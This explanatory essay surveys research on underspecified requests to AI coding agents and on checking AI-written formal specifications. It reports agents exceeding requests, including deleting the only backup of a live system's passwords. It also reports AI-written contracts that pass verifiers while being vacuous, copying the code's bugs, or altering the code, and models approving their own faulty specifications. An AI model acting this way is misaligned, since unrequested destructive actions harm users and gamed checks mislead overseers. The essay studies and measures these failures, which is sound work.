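The results for CLARITI and GPT-5 differ by only three issues, so CLARITI's main improvement is that it asked 41% fewer questions. Without the reward for answerable questions, its success rate fell to 24.4%, almost as low as with no questions. Even with that reward, the full issue contained the answer to only about 37% of CLARITI's questions. Better questions alone will not recover some requirements, because no user could supply them.

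### Tired, mistaken and simulated users

The fifth question in an hour is probably more annoying than the first. Raising c in the ask-or-guess rule can account for this. If c rises from 1 minute to 3 in the original example, guessing becomes the better choice, because the expected time lost by guessing is still only 2 minutes.

Some questions save the user other work. Participants in the TiCoder study reported less mental effort even though they had two tests to judge, perhaps because they had fewer programs to review. Someone who would have accepted the first program without reading it wouldn't get that benefit, and might find the questions annoying.

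Wrong answers from users are harder to deal with. In one TiCoder task, the program had to find the smallest missing number in a sorted list, counting from 0. For [1, 2, 4, 6] the answer is 0. Everyone who saw a test with the output 0 agreed with it, but when participants had to supply the output, half answered 3. Fakhoury and colleagues note that people shown a test with the output 3 might have accepted that too. A wrong answer makes TiCoder discard every correct program, so the researchers recommend letting users skip a test when they are unsure.

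A system could also treat an answer as evidence instead of discarding everything that contradicts it. Suppose the two readings again have probabilities of 80% and 20%, and the user's answers are wrong 10% of the time. If the user chooses the less likely reading, its probability rises to:

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 69%

This leaves a 31% chance that the user made a mistake. With the original costs, the system should check with a second concrete case, provided that the user is unlikely to repeat the mistake.

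Most of these studies used simulated users. AskWise's simulator always gave true answers, and the models that played users in the coding benchmarks had the complete request and showed no impatience. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated user may be more cooperative than a real one. But simulation can also make asking look less useful than it is. HiL-Bench's simulated colleague replies "irrelevant question" to any question that is too broad, whereas a real colleague might guess what the agent needed or mention a problem it hadn't noticed. Simulated users also have a fixed intent from the start, while a real shop owner may not think about pending orders until the system asks.

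Records of real use avoid these problems, but they can't show whether a question was necessary. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed about 500,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. On the most complex tasks, the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Anthropic cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

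## What if the user does not know everything the task requires?

An online shop's checkout keeps timing out, so the owner tells a coding agent to "Add a retry module to pay again". The request is clear, but the shop's logs show that most payments that timed out had gone through, and only the confirmation failed to arrive. If the agent builds the retry as requested, the shop will charge many customers twice.

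Asking the owner to clarify the wording wouldn't stop the program from charging people twice. The owner could say how many times to retry and how long to wait between attempts, and the program would still retry timed-out payments that had gone through. Asking whether those payments had gone through would help, but the agent would have to suspect this first, and the owner may not know the answer, which is in the logs.

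### Stated, inferred and true requirements

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*. In their terms, the *stated requirements* are what the instruction asks for, and the *true requirements* are the conditions the finished work has to meet. The *inferred requirements* are the agent's current estimate of the true requirements, based on the instruction and what it has found in the project. The *specification gap* is the difference between the stated and true requirements.

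Write rᵢ(x) = 1 if the finished work x meets true requirement number i, and 0 if it doesn't. The outcome is:

U(x) = r₁(x) × r₂(x) × … × rₙ(x)

The outcome is 1 only if the work meets every requirement. The simple retry meets the requirement to retry failed payments but not the requirement to charge each order once, so its outcome is 1 × 0 = 0.

The owner may learn about the missing requirement when customers complain about double charges, and then send a new instruction. Or the agent may work out the requirement by reading the logs before it delivers anything. Liu and colleagues call the agent's ability to do this *outcome alignment*.

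The owner in this example already wants each customer to pay once, and would say so if asked. The owner is missing a fact about the payment system, which evidence can supply. Similarly, the shop manager mistook repeated sales for typing errors, and sales receipts could correct that belief.

### Giving agents incomplete instructions

In October 2026, Liu and colleagues introduced TiGanEval, a benchmark of 40 software tasks and 24 research tasks. Each task has five true requirements, which a program checks. AI agents created the tasks from fully specified ones by removing requirements from the instructions and leaving evidence for them in the project's files, records or behaviour. Human experts checked that the evidence settled each requirement and that no file stated it directly. The shortened instructions cover none of the five requirements in 39% of tasks, one requirement in 50% and two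 in 11%.

A language model plays the owner and is limited to what such a person would plausibly know. When the agent submits work that fails, the simulated owner sees one consequence of the failure, such as a double charge, and writes a new instruction.

The researchers compared three conditions. In the full condition, the instruction stated every requirement and the agent submitted once. In the partial condition, the agent got the shortened instruction and a prompt to treat it as evidence and investigate the project. In the literal condition, the agent got the same shortened instruction but was allowed to do only what the owner explicitly requested. Agents could submit up to four times in the partial and literal conditions. The table shows the percentage of tasks in which the eight strongest models met all five requirements.

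| Model | Full | Partial, first submission | Partial, after four | Literal, first submission | Literal, after four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-v2.6-Flash | 82.8 | 18.8 | 45.3 | 6.3 | 20.3 |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 81.3 | 28.1 | 62.5 | 10.9 | 37.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 81.3 | 25.0 | 60.9 | 18.8 | 39.1 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 78.1 | 10.9 | 31.3 | 9.4 | 28.1 |
| Kimi-K3 | 75.0 | 21.9 | 59.4 | 3.1 | 23.4 |
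| GPT-5.6-Terra | 68.8 | 4.7 | 28.1 | 1.6 | 6.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 64.1 | 10.9 | 29.7 | 3.1 | 14.1 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 60.9 | 3.1 | 23.4 | 0.0 | 7.8 |

The agents' success rate on the first submission was 53 to 67 points lower with the partial instruction than with the full one. This measure makes the agents look worse than they were, because missing a single requirement counts as failure. The average share of requirements they met fell less, by 23 to 43 points.

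Every model succeeded more often after four literal submissions than on its first attempt at inference. Whether this favours literal execution depends on how much effort or harm each round of complaints involves. The owner can report a misplaced button in a short message, but a double charge takes money from a customer.

Agents had more trouble with the research tasks than with the software tasks. Their first partial submissions earned 30% to 66% of the score they got with full instructions on research, compared with 56% to 81% on software. Liu and colleagues suggest that a missing software requirement often shows up when the agent runs the program, whereas a missing control in an experiment causes no error, so the agent has to notice it in the records. The study didn't test any Claude or Gemini models.

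### Evidence that agents did not use

Complaints from the simulated owner helped, but mostly with the problem they described. Agents met 37% to 59% of the reported requirements by the next submission, but at most 18% of the remaining ones before anyone mentioned them. Of the reported requirements that were still unmet two submissions later, the same model met 84% when it had the full instruction. The agents could evidently meet most of these requirements but didn't infer the rule behind the complaint.

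In one task, the owner reports that a program finished reading a web response without releasing its connection. The program must also release the connection when a response fails or when it stops reading a response halfway. An agent that fixes only the reported case leaves the other two broken, and may then write a test that covers only the reported case.

Liu and colleagues also gave three models a planning phase, in which the models could investigate the project but not edit it until they had written a plan. Success stayed at 3.1% for GPT-5.6-Luna and fell from 21.9% to 17.2% for Kimi-K3 and from 25.0% to 21.9% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The agents often stopped exploring too early, then carried out a plan that covered only part of the task. Because these agents had only one submission and still scored low, the low first-submission scores in the main test probably did not come from agents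 treating the first of four submissions as a draft.

The researchers then examined 100 failed attempts from the partial condition and assigned each one a main cause.

| Main cause | Failures |
|---|---|
| The agent used its own rule instead of the one the project documents | 25 |
| The agent's own test run printed the violation, but it didn't fix it | 21 |
| The agent fixed the reported case but not the rule behind it | 11 |
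| The agent followed the owner's mistaken belief despite contrary records | 10 |
| The agent never ran the test that would have revealed the problem | 5 |
| A repair broke something that had worked | 4 |
| The agent broke down, for example by repeating the same action | 24 |

Small models accounted for 14 of the 24 breakdowns. Only ten failures involved following a mistaken owner, a risk the prompt had warned the agents about. In 46 failures, the agent either overrode a documented rule or ignored the result of a test it had just run.

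### Incomplete instructions in real work

Liu and colleagues analysed 100 sessions from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a public collection of real conversations with coding agents. In 56% of the sessions, the first instruction omitted something that later proved necessary. In those sessions, an agent could have inferred 52% of the useful requirements that users added later.

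The annotators judged that an agent could have worked out about half of the missing requirements from the evidence available just before the user spoke, including errors that the agent's work had already caused. Some of these requirements may have become apparent only after a failed attempt. The other 48% had to come from the user.

Research plans have similar gaps. *IdeaAMBIG* (Ma, Zhao et al., 2026) contains 660 descriptions of research methods, each with one missing, ambiguous or contradictory detail that two competent programmers might resolve differently. One plan requires a comparison model of matching size but omits the number of active parameters. People found 163 of the gaps while trying to use or reproduce published work, and the researchers created the rest.

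The best of 13 models, GPT-5.6-Sol, fully identified only 9.6% of the real gaps, a score that also requires the right category labels. It found the right gap 16.0% of the time when the labels are ignored in scoring, and 40% of the time on a sample of 50 where it didn't have to assign labels. When told what the gap was, it proposed a suitable question or source to check 80.6% of the time. Sullutrone and colleagues also found that, when working on database questions, models write good questions once the missing information has been identified.

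Ma and colleagues also had a model write programs from 20 plans. Supplying the missing detail raised the share of programs that passed all the tests from 45% to 85%, and the share that used the intended method from 30% to 90%. So at least three of the 20 programs written without the detail passed the tests but used a different method.

### When there is no requirement to find yet

TiGanEval assumes that the true requirements exist before the agent starts and that a program can check them. This is reasonable for double charges but less obvious for some other tasks. In one, the agent builds a nightly check for changed server settings. If a problem disappears and later returns, the program must create a new record instead of reopening the old one. The project's past records establish this requirement, so a careful engineer would follow it, but an owner who saw both versions might prefer to reopen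 the old record.

If the user hasn't formed a preference, no record will contain it. In *DiscoverLLM*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe someone who asks for a personal essay and dislikes the tone of the draft but can't say why. Asking what tone they want doesn't help, because they don't know. After seeing one draft that is too emotional and another that is too distant, they realise they want something restrained but still revealing.

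One study trained small models with a simulated user who can't name a preference until the model has suggested it or shown something close to it. The study also tested untrained models that were prompted to help users discover what they want. With this prompt, Llama mostly asked clarifying questions that the simulated user couldn't answer, and it uncovered fewer preferences than without the prompt. Qwen offered concrete options and did better on creative writing.

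In a study of 75 people with writing tasks, 84% of those who used the trained model rated the conversation at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% of those who used the untrained one. With about 25 people in each group, that difference amounts to one person. Some participants found the number of options overwhelming.

Even this simulated user's hidden preferences are fixed from the start. A real person may form a preference in response to what the assistant shows them, so the assistant has some influence over the result. For example, when someone is merging customer lists, the sample records the assistant shows them could affect which matching rule they choose.

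### The case for doing only what the user asked

An agent that looks for unstated requirements may act on ones that don't exist. In a test from *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a user asked an agent to tidy a folder with some junk and an old backup file in it. The backup held the only copy of the passwords for a live system, and three of the four agent products deleted it.

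Across 500 harmless tasks, agents went beyond the request in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs in three products that let them proceed freely. In OpenHands, which asks before continuing, the range was 0.2% to 4.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the product, so the rate doesn't depend on the model alone.

*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) had three models continue 100 real coding sessions in which the simulated user only asked questions, such as why a program was slow. Kimi K3 changed files in 31 cases and GPT-5.6 Terra in six. Some of these edits affected only comments or documentation, which a human reviewer didn't consider a problem. Kimi K3 was also better at finding unstated requirements in TiGanEval. Its first partial submission met 69% of all requirements, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Two models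 are too few to show that the same tendency explains both results, but a developer who trains a model to find unstated requirements or to avoid unrequested edits should check how the training affects the other behavior.

Developers sometimes object to unrequested work. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, found 16,118 problems that developers complained about in 20,574 real sessions. In 10.2% of these problems, the agent went beyond the request, sometimes by treating a question as permission to change code. In 27%, it misread what the developer wanted. Because the study counts only complaints, it can't show how often developers welcomed an unrequested fix.

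*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports unrequested draft or test files in up to 79% of runs on system tasks. This figure needs careful interpretation because, although leaving a test script behind is untidy, the agent may have needed it to investigate the problem.

Literal execution is also easier to predict and review. And the owner may know something the agent doesn't. For example, the payment company may already block repeat charges, which would make the simple retry safe.

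### The case for inference

An agent that follows instructions literally leaves the owner to notice a problem the owner doesn't know about. In the payment example, the owner learns of the problem only after it affects customers. In TiGanEval, the share of requirements agents met on their first submission was 16 to 34 percentage points lower when they followed instructions literally than when they tried to infer what was missing.

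Even a requirement the user states can depend on information found elsewhere. In the server task, the owner explicitly asks for a check that ignores the order of the settings, but the full rule for comparing and storing settings is in the project's files. GPT-5.6-Luna followed the request literally and failed this requirement in all four submissions.

Anthropic and OpenAI both ask their models to take a middle course. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) want Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". If Claude notices other bugs while fixing one, it should point them out but not necessarily fix them. OpenAI (2025) tells its models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask the user when appropriate. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI expects agents to fill in missing details while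 limiting side effects.

Setting different limits for investigating and acting resolves much of the disagreement. Reading the payment logs changes nothing, and most of the harm in these studies came from edits and deletions. An agent can therefore be allowed to search widely for missing requirements without being allowed to act on all of them.

### Reporting inferred requirements before acting

Before writing the retry code, the agent could tell the owner that most timed-out payments had gone through, show the log entries, and propose checking each payment's status before retrying it. The owner might never have thought of this requirement but could judge it in a minute. If the payment company already blocks repeat charges, the owner could say so.

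Citing evidence for each inferred requirement would also make some mistakes easier to catch. In the 25 failures where the agent replaced a documented rule with its own, it would have had no source to cite for its rule. Reporting inferred requirements wouldn't help if the agent never opened the logs, because it would have nothing to report.

TiGanEval's planning phase didn't test this idea. The agent saved its plan to a file and started work without the owner's approval. It could ask questions, but the simulated owner had instructions to say "I do not know" when a question went beyond its knowledge. A real owner could learn from reading the log entries. The low rates for OpenHands suggest that stopping to ask reduces unrequested actions, though an agent that stops early also has fewer chances to take them.

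Asking the owner to approve every inference would take too much of their time. As with clarifying questions, the decision to ask should depend on how much harm a mistake could do. An agent could make an easily reversible change and mention it afterwards, but it should wait for approval before charging a card or deleting a file. It would also help to separate what the owner requested, what the project's records support and what the agent merely recommends, because an owner faced with one long list may approve it all without reading it.

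## Can AI write the specification, and how would anyone check it?

In the payment example, an agent that infers the requirement "charge each order at most once" could report it as a condition that a computer checks against the code. The owner could then approve the condition without reading the program, but would be relying on the condition being right.

### Choosing how much to specify

Lahiri argues that better code generation alone won't make AI-written code reliable. In Lahiri's view, AI should also translate requests into specifications a computer can check, which Lahiri calls intent formalization. Tools for testing programs and proving them correct have matured over decades, but they need a specification to check programs against. Developers can decide how much to specify. For a script that will run once, it may be enough to test a few inputs for which plausible programs give different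 outputs, while a login system may justify a full proof.

Some of the evidence for this approach comes from Defects4J, a collection of past bugs in Java projects. Endres and colleagues had language models write postconditions from the descriptions of faulty methods. A postcondition caught a bug if it failed on the faulty code but passed the project's tests on the repaired code. The models' postconditions caught 64 of 525 bugs, about one in eight. One faulty method, which reverses the direction of a line, lost precision after about ten digits. GPT-4 wrote a postcondition requiring the new direction to be exactly the negative of the old one, and the method failed it. A developer without the repaired code would still have to work out whether a failure like this came from the code or from the postcondition.

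Stronger specifications are harder to get right. On HumanEval problems, 63% of GPT-4's postconditions were correct when the prompt asked for the whole behaviour, and 77% when it asked for only one aspect. But the correct postconditions for the whole behaviour rejected 85% of faulty programs on average, compared with 52% for the simpler ones. Newer models presumably do better on both.

3DGen produces the most complete kind of specification. As Lahiri describes it, AI agents read the published English description of a network format and translate it into a specialised language called 3D. Another tool then turns the 3D text into a parser (a program that reads incoming data) and guarantees that the two match. 3DGen has produced parsers for 20 standard formats, including the one computers use to look up web addresses. The guarantee doesn't cover the translation from English. The agents generate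 test data to check that translation and revise the 3D text accordingly.

These formats have detailed public descriptions, and the HumanEval problems are small and self-contained. Lahiri acknowledges that it is less clear what a postcondition should require of a machine-learning pipeline, or how to specify a change to an existing program.

### Contracts that accept wrong answers

A proof shows that a program satisfies its specification. Suppose someone asks for a program that sorts a list, and the contract requires the output to be in increasing order. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) points out that a program that ignores its input and returns an empty list satisfies this contract, because an empty list has no items out of order. The contract also has to require the output to contain the same items as the input.

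Experts can miss this kind of mistake too. Lahiri describes a contract that GPT-4 wrote in the language Dafny for finding the elements that two lists, `a` and `b`, have in common. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong". Its main condition was:

`forall x :: x in result ==> (InArray(a, x) && InArray(b, x))`

The arrow `==>` means "if … then", so everything in the result must be in both lists. But the result doesn't have to include every common element, so an empty result is again acceptable. Replacing `==>` with `<==>`, which means "if and only if", corrects this by also requiring every element that is in both lists to be in the result.

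A second condition in the contract forbids repeated elements, so for [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] it accepts [2] but not [2, 2]. In Lahiri's example of a session with TiCoder, which asks users about tests, the user also rejects [2, 2]. But someone comparing two stock lists might want both copies. Only the user can decide whether to keep duplicates, and the logical repair doesn't help with that choice.

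### Measuring soundness and completeness

A specification is *sound* if it accepts every correct behaviour and *complete* if it rejects every incorrect one. Nobody can list all the correct behaviours, so researchers estimate both properties from tests. For a specification S and a set of tests T, each pairing an input i with a correct output o:

S is sound on T if S(i, o) is true for every test in T

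completeness on T = altered outputs that S rejects / all altered outputs

Each altered output is a correct output with a change, such as an added or removed element. The table shows the measure applied to the common-elements contract for the input lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4].

| Output | Original contract | Repaired contract |
|---|---|---|
| [2, 3], the correct output | accepts | accepts |
| [ ] | accepts | rejects |
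| [2] | accepts | rejects |
| [2, 4] | rejects | rejects |
| [2, 2, 3] | rejects | rejects |

Both contracts are sound on this test. The original rejects two of the four altered outputs, so its completeness is 50%, while the repaired contract rejects all four, for 100%. The measure doesn't require a program, so a developer can check a specification before anyone writes the code.

The score depends on the choice of tests and alterations. If every altered output had contained a number outside the two lists, the original contract would have scored 100%. An altered output can also be correct. For example, [3, 2] is wrong only if the user cares about the order, so a contract that accepts it shouldn't necessarily lose marks.

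### Contracts that pass the verifier but say little

Specifications can pass verification at a high rate and still have serious weaknesses. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) examined 14,936 contracts for Java methods that two older tools and six language models had written and a verifier had accepted. Of these contracts, 22.7% had no postcondition. In 1,888 cases, the output was the original program with no contract, which the verifier accepted because there was nothing to prove. In another 5.6%, the model had changed the code it was supposed to describe.

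Other contracts were too weak in one part and too strong in another. For example, one method switches the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. A model's contract for this method required a lowercase letter to become some uppercase letter, so it would have allowed "a" to become "Q". Its precondition also excluded valid inputs such as "+".

Spec-Harness measures soundness and completeness separately for the precondition and the postcondition. It replaces the method with a fixed input and output, then runs the verifier to prove that the contract accepts or rejects them. The table shows how two useless contracts would score.

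| Measure | Contract that allows everything | Contract whose precondition no input can meet |
|---|---|---|
| Postcondition accepts correct outputs | 100% | 100% |
| Postcondition rejects altered outputs | 0% | 0% |
| Precondition accepts valid inputs | 100% | 0% |
| Precondition rejects inputs that make the method fail | 0%, except for null inputs | 100% |

A contract restricts the output only for inputs that meet its precondition. If no input meets it, every program satisfies the contract. This was the main problem with Houdini, one of the older tools. Houdini starts with many possible conditions and removes those the verifier disproves. The verifier never disproves a precondition, so contradictory preconditions stay in the contract. Houdini had the highest verification rates in the study, 94% on one benchmark and 67% on the other. But among its verified contracts with a postcondition,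 90.7% had a precondition that excluded every valid input.

Overall, only 35.6% of the verified contracts accepted at least three quarters of the correct outputs and rejected at least three quarters of the altered ones. This measure is approximate, based on five tests per method. When two people judged whether each of 100 contracts was adequate, their judgement matched the measure in 67 cases. Most of the models are also old.

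The scores were useful as feedback. On one benchmark, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote adequate contracts for 60% of the tasks without Spec-Harness and 75% with it. On the other, the share rose from 25% to 41%. Claude Code improved from 52% to 62% and from 23% to 28%, respectively. However, the share of its contracts that passed the verifier fell from 86% to 74% and from 68% to 45%, because stronger contracts are harder to prove. Anyone judging Claude Code by verification rate alone would have concluded that the feedback made it worse.

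### Specifications that copy the code's mistakes

Misu and colleagues treat the existing program as correct, so their scores measure how well a contract describes that program. Suppose a program should count exam marks of 50 or more but counts only marks above 50. A contract that also requires "above 50" will pass the verifier and hide the mistake.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, tested this with programs that people had written for programming contests. Three models received each problem's description and a program, without being told whether the program was correct, and wrote a specification. A faulty program should fail verification against a faithful specification. Each model wrote a specification that was valid and classified as faithful for only about a quarter of the 903 faulty programs.

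| Result for faulty programs | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid specification, faithful to the description | 222 | 235 | 219 |
| Program passed because the specification copied its behaviour | 48 | 27 | 36 |
| Program passed because the specification was too weak | 35 | 6 | 33 |

Most of the remaining specifications were invalid, wrong in some other way, or impossible to classify automatically. The researchers couldn't classify 303 of GPT-5.5's specifications, some of which may have been faithful. They also turned off the models' extended reasoning, so the results may understate what the models can do.

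Altogether, faulty programs passed verification 185 times, and in 60% of those cases the specification had copied the program's behaviour. Stronger contracts wouldn't prevent this, because a contract can specify the wrong behaviour very precisely.

Trying to make a proof succeed can also encourage copying from the code. In one problem, a diamond of cells grows step by step, and the program must calculate how many cells the nth diamond contains. A correct program calculates 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 was given only the code, it used the same formula in the specification, and the proof succeeded immediately. When it was also given the problem, it wrote a specification that followed the step-by-step definition. This specification was closer to the request, but the verifier couldn't prove that it always agrees with the formula. Across the three models, 22.7% of the specifications for correct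 programs passed when the models were given only the code, compared with 18.5% when they were also given the description.

### Writing the specification from the request

One safeguard is to write the specification without looking at the code. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models 581 programming-contest problems and asked for a precondition and a postcondition for each. It converted these into runnable code and tested them on valid and invalid inputs and on correct and incorrect outputs. Many of the tests came from contestants' attempts to break each other's programs, so they included unusual cases that a routine test might miss. (The paper uses "sound" and "complete" in the opposite sense from the one here.)

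Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote specifications that passed every test for 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex for 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 for 51.1%. The other three models scored between 21.5% and 25.5%. All six are behind today's best models. GPT-5.3-Codex rarely failed because the problems themselves were too hard. Of 187 problems for which it had written a wrong specification and every input had a single correct output, it solved 153 correctly in Python.

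One way to find mistakes in a specification is to test each part of the request separately. In Ye, Yang and colleagues' *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (2026), a model divides a request into single requirements and writes tests for each. A request for the most frequent element of a list might become three requirements: the list can't be empty, the result must occur at least as often as any other element, and a rule must settle ties. If the specification accepts the wrong element in a tie, the failed test is linked to the tie rule, so the system repairs only that part. With Claude Opus 4.5, this method scored 86.6% on the VERINA benchmark.

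The expected outputs in those tests come from a reference program, which a model may also have written. Where the request leaves something open, the tests can therefore repeat a guess built into that program.

Output tests can also miss errors in which inputs a specification accepts. *Beyond Type-checking* (Nair, Liu and colleagues, 2026) constructs a specification that scores perfectly on every output test, but whose precondition rejects every input the program needs to handle. The example doesn't show how often models write such specifications.

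### Translating the specification back into English

A language model can also compare a request with a specification directly, but it may overlook mistakes. When GPT-5.3-Codex judged its own specifications in Agarwal and colleagues' study, it approved 49 of the 191 that tests had shown to be wrong. Amster and colleagues suggest that seeing the request contributes to such errors, because a model that has just read "sort a list" is primed for a contract about sorting and may read a missing condition into it.

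Their tool, claimcheck, therefore separates reading the contract from judging it. In one example, the request is to remove the front element of an array `a` and return the rest as `c`. The contract contains this condition:

`ensures a[0..a.Length - 1] == c[..]`

The check works as follows:

1. One model receives the contract without the request and describes it in English. Here it writes that `c` contains all the elements of `a` except the last.
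2. A second model receives the request and this description, but not the contract. It compares the two and reports that the request removes the first element while the description removes the last.

A verifier would have accepted the contract if the program had made the same mistake. The difference between "first" and "last" is easy to see in English.

Amster and colleagues tested claimcheck on 3,234 pairs of an English text and a formal one. Most benchmarks of this kind contain correct pairs and copies with errors added, so a judge can score well by noticing which texts look edited. To prevent this, the researchers also rewrote many correct texts without changing their meaning, for example by adding a condition that is always true. These rewrites make up about a third of the benchmark.

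The table gives the average, in per cent, of the share of faithful texts accepted and the share of unfaithful texts rejected. The four columns are languages for writing proofs or verified programs. The single judge with hints received the same list of harmless rewrites and common errors as claimcheck's second model.

| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge that sees both texts | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
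| Single judge with hints | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| claimcheck, if the second model also sees the formal text | 84.8 | 87.2 | 83.5 | 91.7 |
| claimcheck | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

The fairest comparison is with the judge that had the same hints, which claimcheck beat by 4.2 to 6.0 points, mostly by approving more of the faithful texts. On Lean, however, claimcheck rejected 88.4% of unfaithful texts, while that judge rejected 95.9%. For someone who mainly wants to avoid approving a bad specification, this could outweigh the better average.

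The researchers also tested which parts of the method mattered. Letting the first model see the request lowered the score by 0.8 to 3.0 points, and more of the unfaithful texts were missed, as expected if the request influences how a model reads the contract. In the version where the second model also sees the formal text, skipping the English description lowered the score by 2.8 to 6.0 points.

These results came from Claude Haiku 4.5 as the first model and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the second. With Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest judge tested, the advantage nearly disappeared. A single call to that model with hints scored between 92.2 and 95.6, and claimcheck was within a point of it on every language. However, this comparison included only the version in which the second model also sees the formal text, which was the weaker version for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Keeping the formal text from a strong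 judge might still help.

The benchmark is also easier than real work. Only the 362 Dafny pairs concern programs, while the others are competition mathematics statements. In Isabelle and Rocq, most of the unfaithful statements just negate the correct one.

Earlier results for this kind of translation are mixed. According to Amster and colleagues, the 2024 system Clover regenerated a program's description from its contract and asked GPT-4 whether the new description matched the original. Clover accepted all 60 correct examples but, with a single attempt, rejected only 40% to 70% of the incorrect ones, depending on their type. In a 2025 study of mathematical statements, translating back into English did worse than showing a model both texts.

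claimcheck can find a difference between the request and the contract, but not between the request and what the user meant. Suppose a contract for "remove duplicates" drops every number that occurs more than once. The second model may reasonably decide that this matches the request, although the person with the mailing list wanted to keep one copy of each. That person could notice the mistake by reading the first model's description, so it would be worth showing it to the user as well as to the judge.

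### Checking the checks

All these methods compare a specification with something else that can also be wrong, such as a test, an English description or another specification. Nair and colleagues found an example in an existing benchmark. The task is to calculate the area of a triangle, but because of a misplaced condition, the benchmark's reference specification applies the formula only when the base is zero. It would therefore accept an area of 999 for a triangle with base 2 and height 3. The model's specification correctly requires an area of 3.

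Amster and colleagues report that researchers who reviewed another benchmark's specifications by hand judged about a tenth of them too weak and a further sixth poorly translated from the task.

It can also be unclear whether a failed check means that the specification is wrong or that the prover couldn't find a proof. In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) used a language model as the prover, to try to show that specifications accepted known correct outputs. The best model's specifications passed all the checks for 28% of 164 tasks. But specifications written and reviewed by human experts passed the checks on correct outputs for only 30%, with the same prover. Most of the failures therefore probably came from the prover, and the 28% probably understates how many of the model's specifications were good.

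A formal specification written to check another one needs checking too, so the process has to end with something a person can judge directly. The experts who approved the common-elements contract were reading a logical formula. If a tool had shown them that the contract allowed an empty result for [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], they would almost certainly have noticed the mistake.

Software can search for such cases. Amster and colleagues mention AlphaVerus, a system that tries to write a trivial program that satisfies a specification. If it succeeds, the specification is probably too weak. A tool could also look for two different outputs that a contract allows for the same input and ask the user whether both are acceptable. This would reveal missing conditions, but not a condition that is precise and wrong. To find one of those, the user has to check whether the output is right in cases where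 the specification permits only one.

### The older debate about program proofs

Computer scientists argued about the value of program proofs long before AI could write them. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to trust a proof because other people read it, discuss it and use it in their own work. They said hardly anyone would read proofs about programs, because these are long and tedious. They also pointed out that a program is formal but the need behind it is not, so the step between them must be informal.

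James Fetzer made a different objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). A proof can establish facts about an abstract program, but only observation can show whether a physical computer behaves as the proof assumes. The software a program depends on can also behave differently from what a proof assumes, as the MySQL bug in He and colleagues' tests showed.

Proof checkers resolve much of the first objection. A small program can check every step of a proof, so people don't need to read the proof. They do need to read the specification, because no proof checker can determine whether it captures what someone wanted. Supporters of verification reply that a short specification is easier to read than long code. This is clearly true for sorting. However long or complicated a sorting program is, its specification only needs to require that the output is in order and contains the same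 items as the input.

For larger programs, the best support for this reply comes from specifications written in English. *AfterVibe* (Paltenghi and Chandra, 2026) studied 72 coding tasks that developers at Meta had completed with AI. For each task, a model read the conversation and the finished code and wrote a specification, which was on average 5.6 times shorter than the code change. To test whether the specifications left out anything important, a second AI agent rebuilt each change from its specification alone. The rebuilt code scored an average of 5.06 out of 6 for matching the original, and 5.74 after the system revised the specifications. In the paper's main example, code rebuilt from the developer's own summary scored only 0.5.

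These results show that a much shorter text can preserve most of what matters about the code. Paltenghi and Chandra haven't yet tested whether people find more mistakes by reading it, but they plan to. The model wrote each specification after seeing the code, so it could have described a bug as a requirement, and the second agent would then have reproduced the bug.

How much reading a specification saves also depends on the task. In the paper's main example, the specification is still nearly 10,000 characters long and includes 34 requirements. For a database query, a complete specification may be no shorter than the query. "Add up the amounts of last year's completed orders" translates almost word for word into SQL, and a formal version would probably be as hard for the shop owner to read as the SQL. The owner could more easily check the total the query returns for three sample orders, one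 of them pending.

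## What does this show about specifying goals for AI systems?

A database query is one of the easiest things to request from an AI system and check. It has an exact meaning, a computer can run it in a fraction of a second, and a tool can sometimes prove that it returns the same results as another query on every permitted database. Even so, a shop owner who asks for "total revenue" can receive a query that counts the wrong orders. More trouble seems likely when the owner gives an AI agent a broader goal, such as looking after the shop's customers.

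*Alignment* is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. *Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope*, an undated post in the newsletter Structure and Guarantees, treats alignment and writing software specifications as two versions of an old problem, that of a genie who grants a wish too literally.

### The argument from software

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

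1. Queries and programs have exact meanings, run cheaply and have strong checkers.
2. The specification gap persists there anyway.
3. Goals for general AI systems are broader and less formal.
4. So better verification alone will not close the gap for general AI systems.

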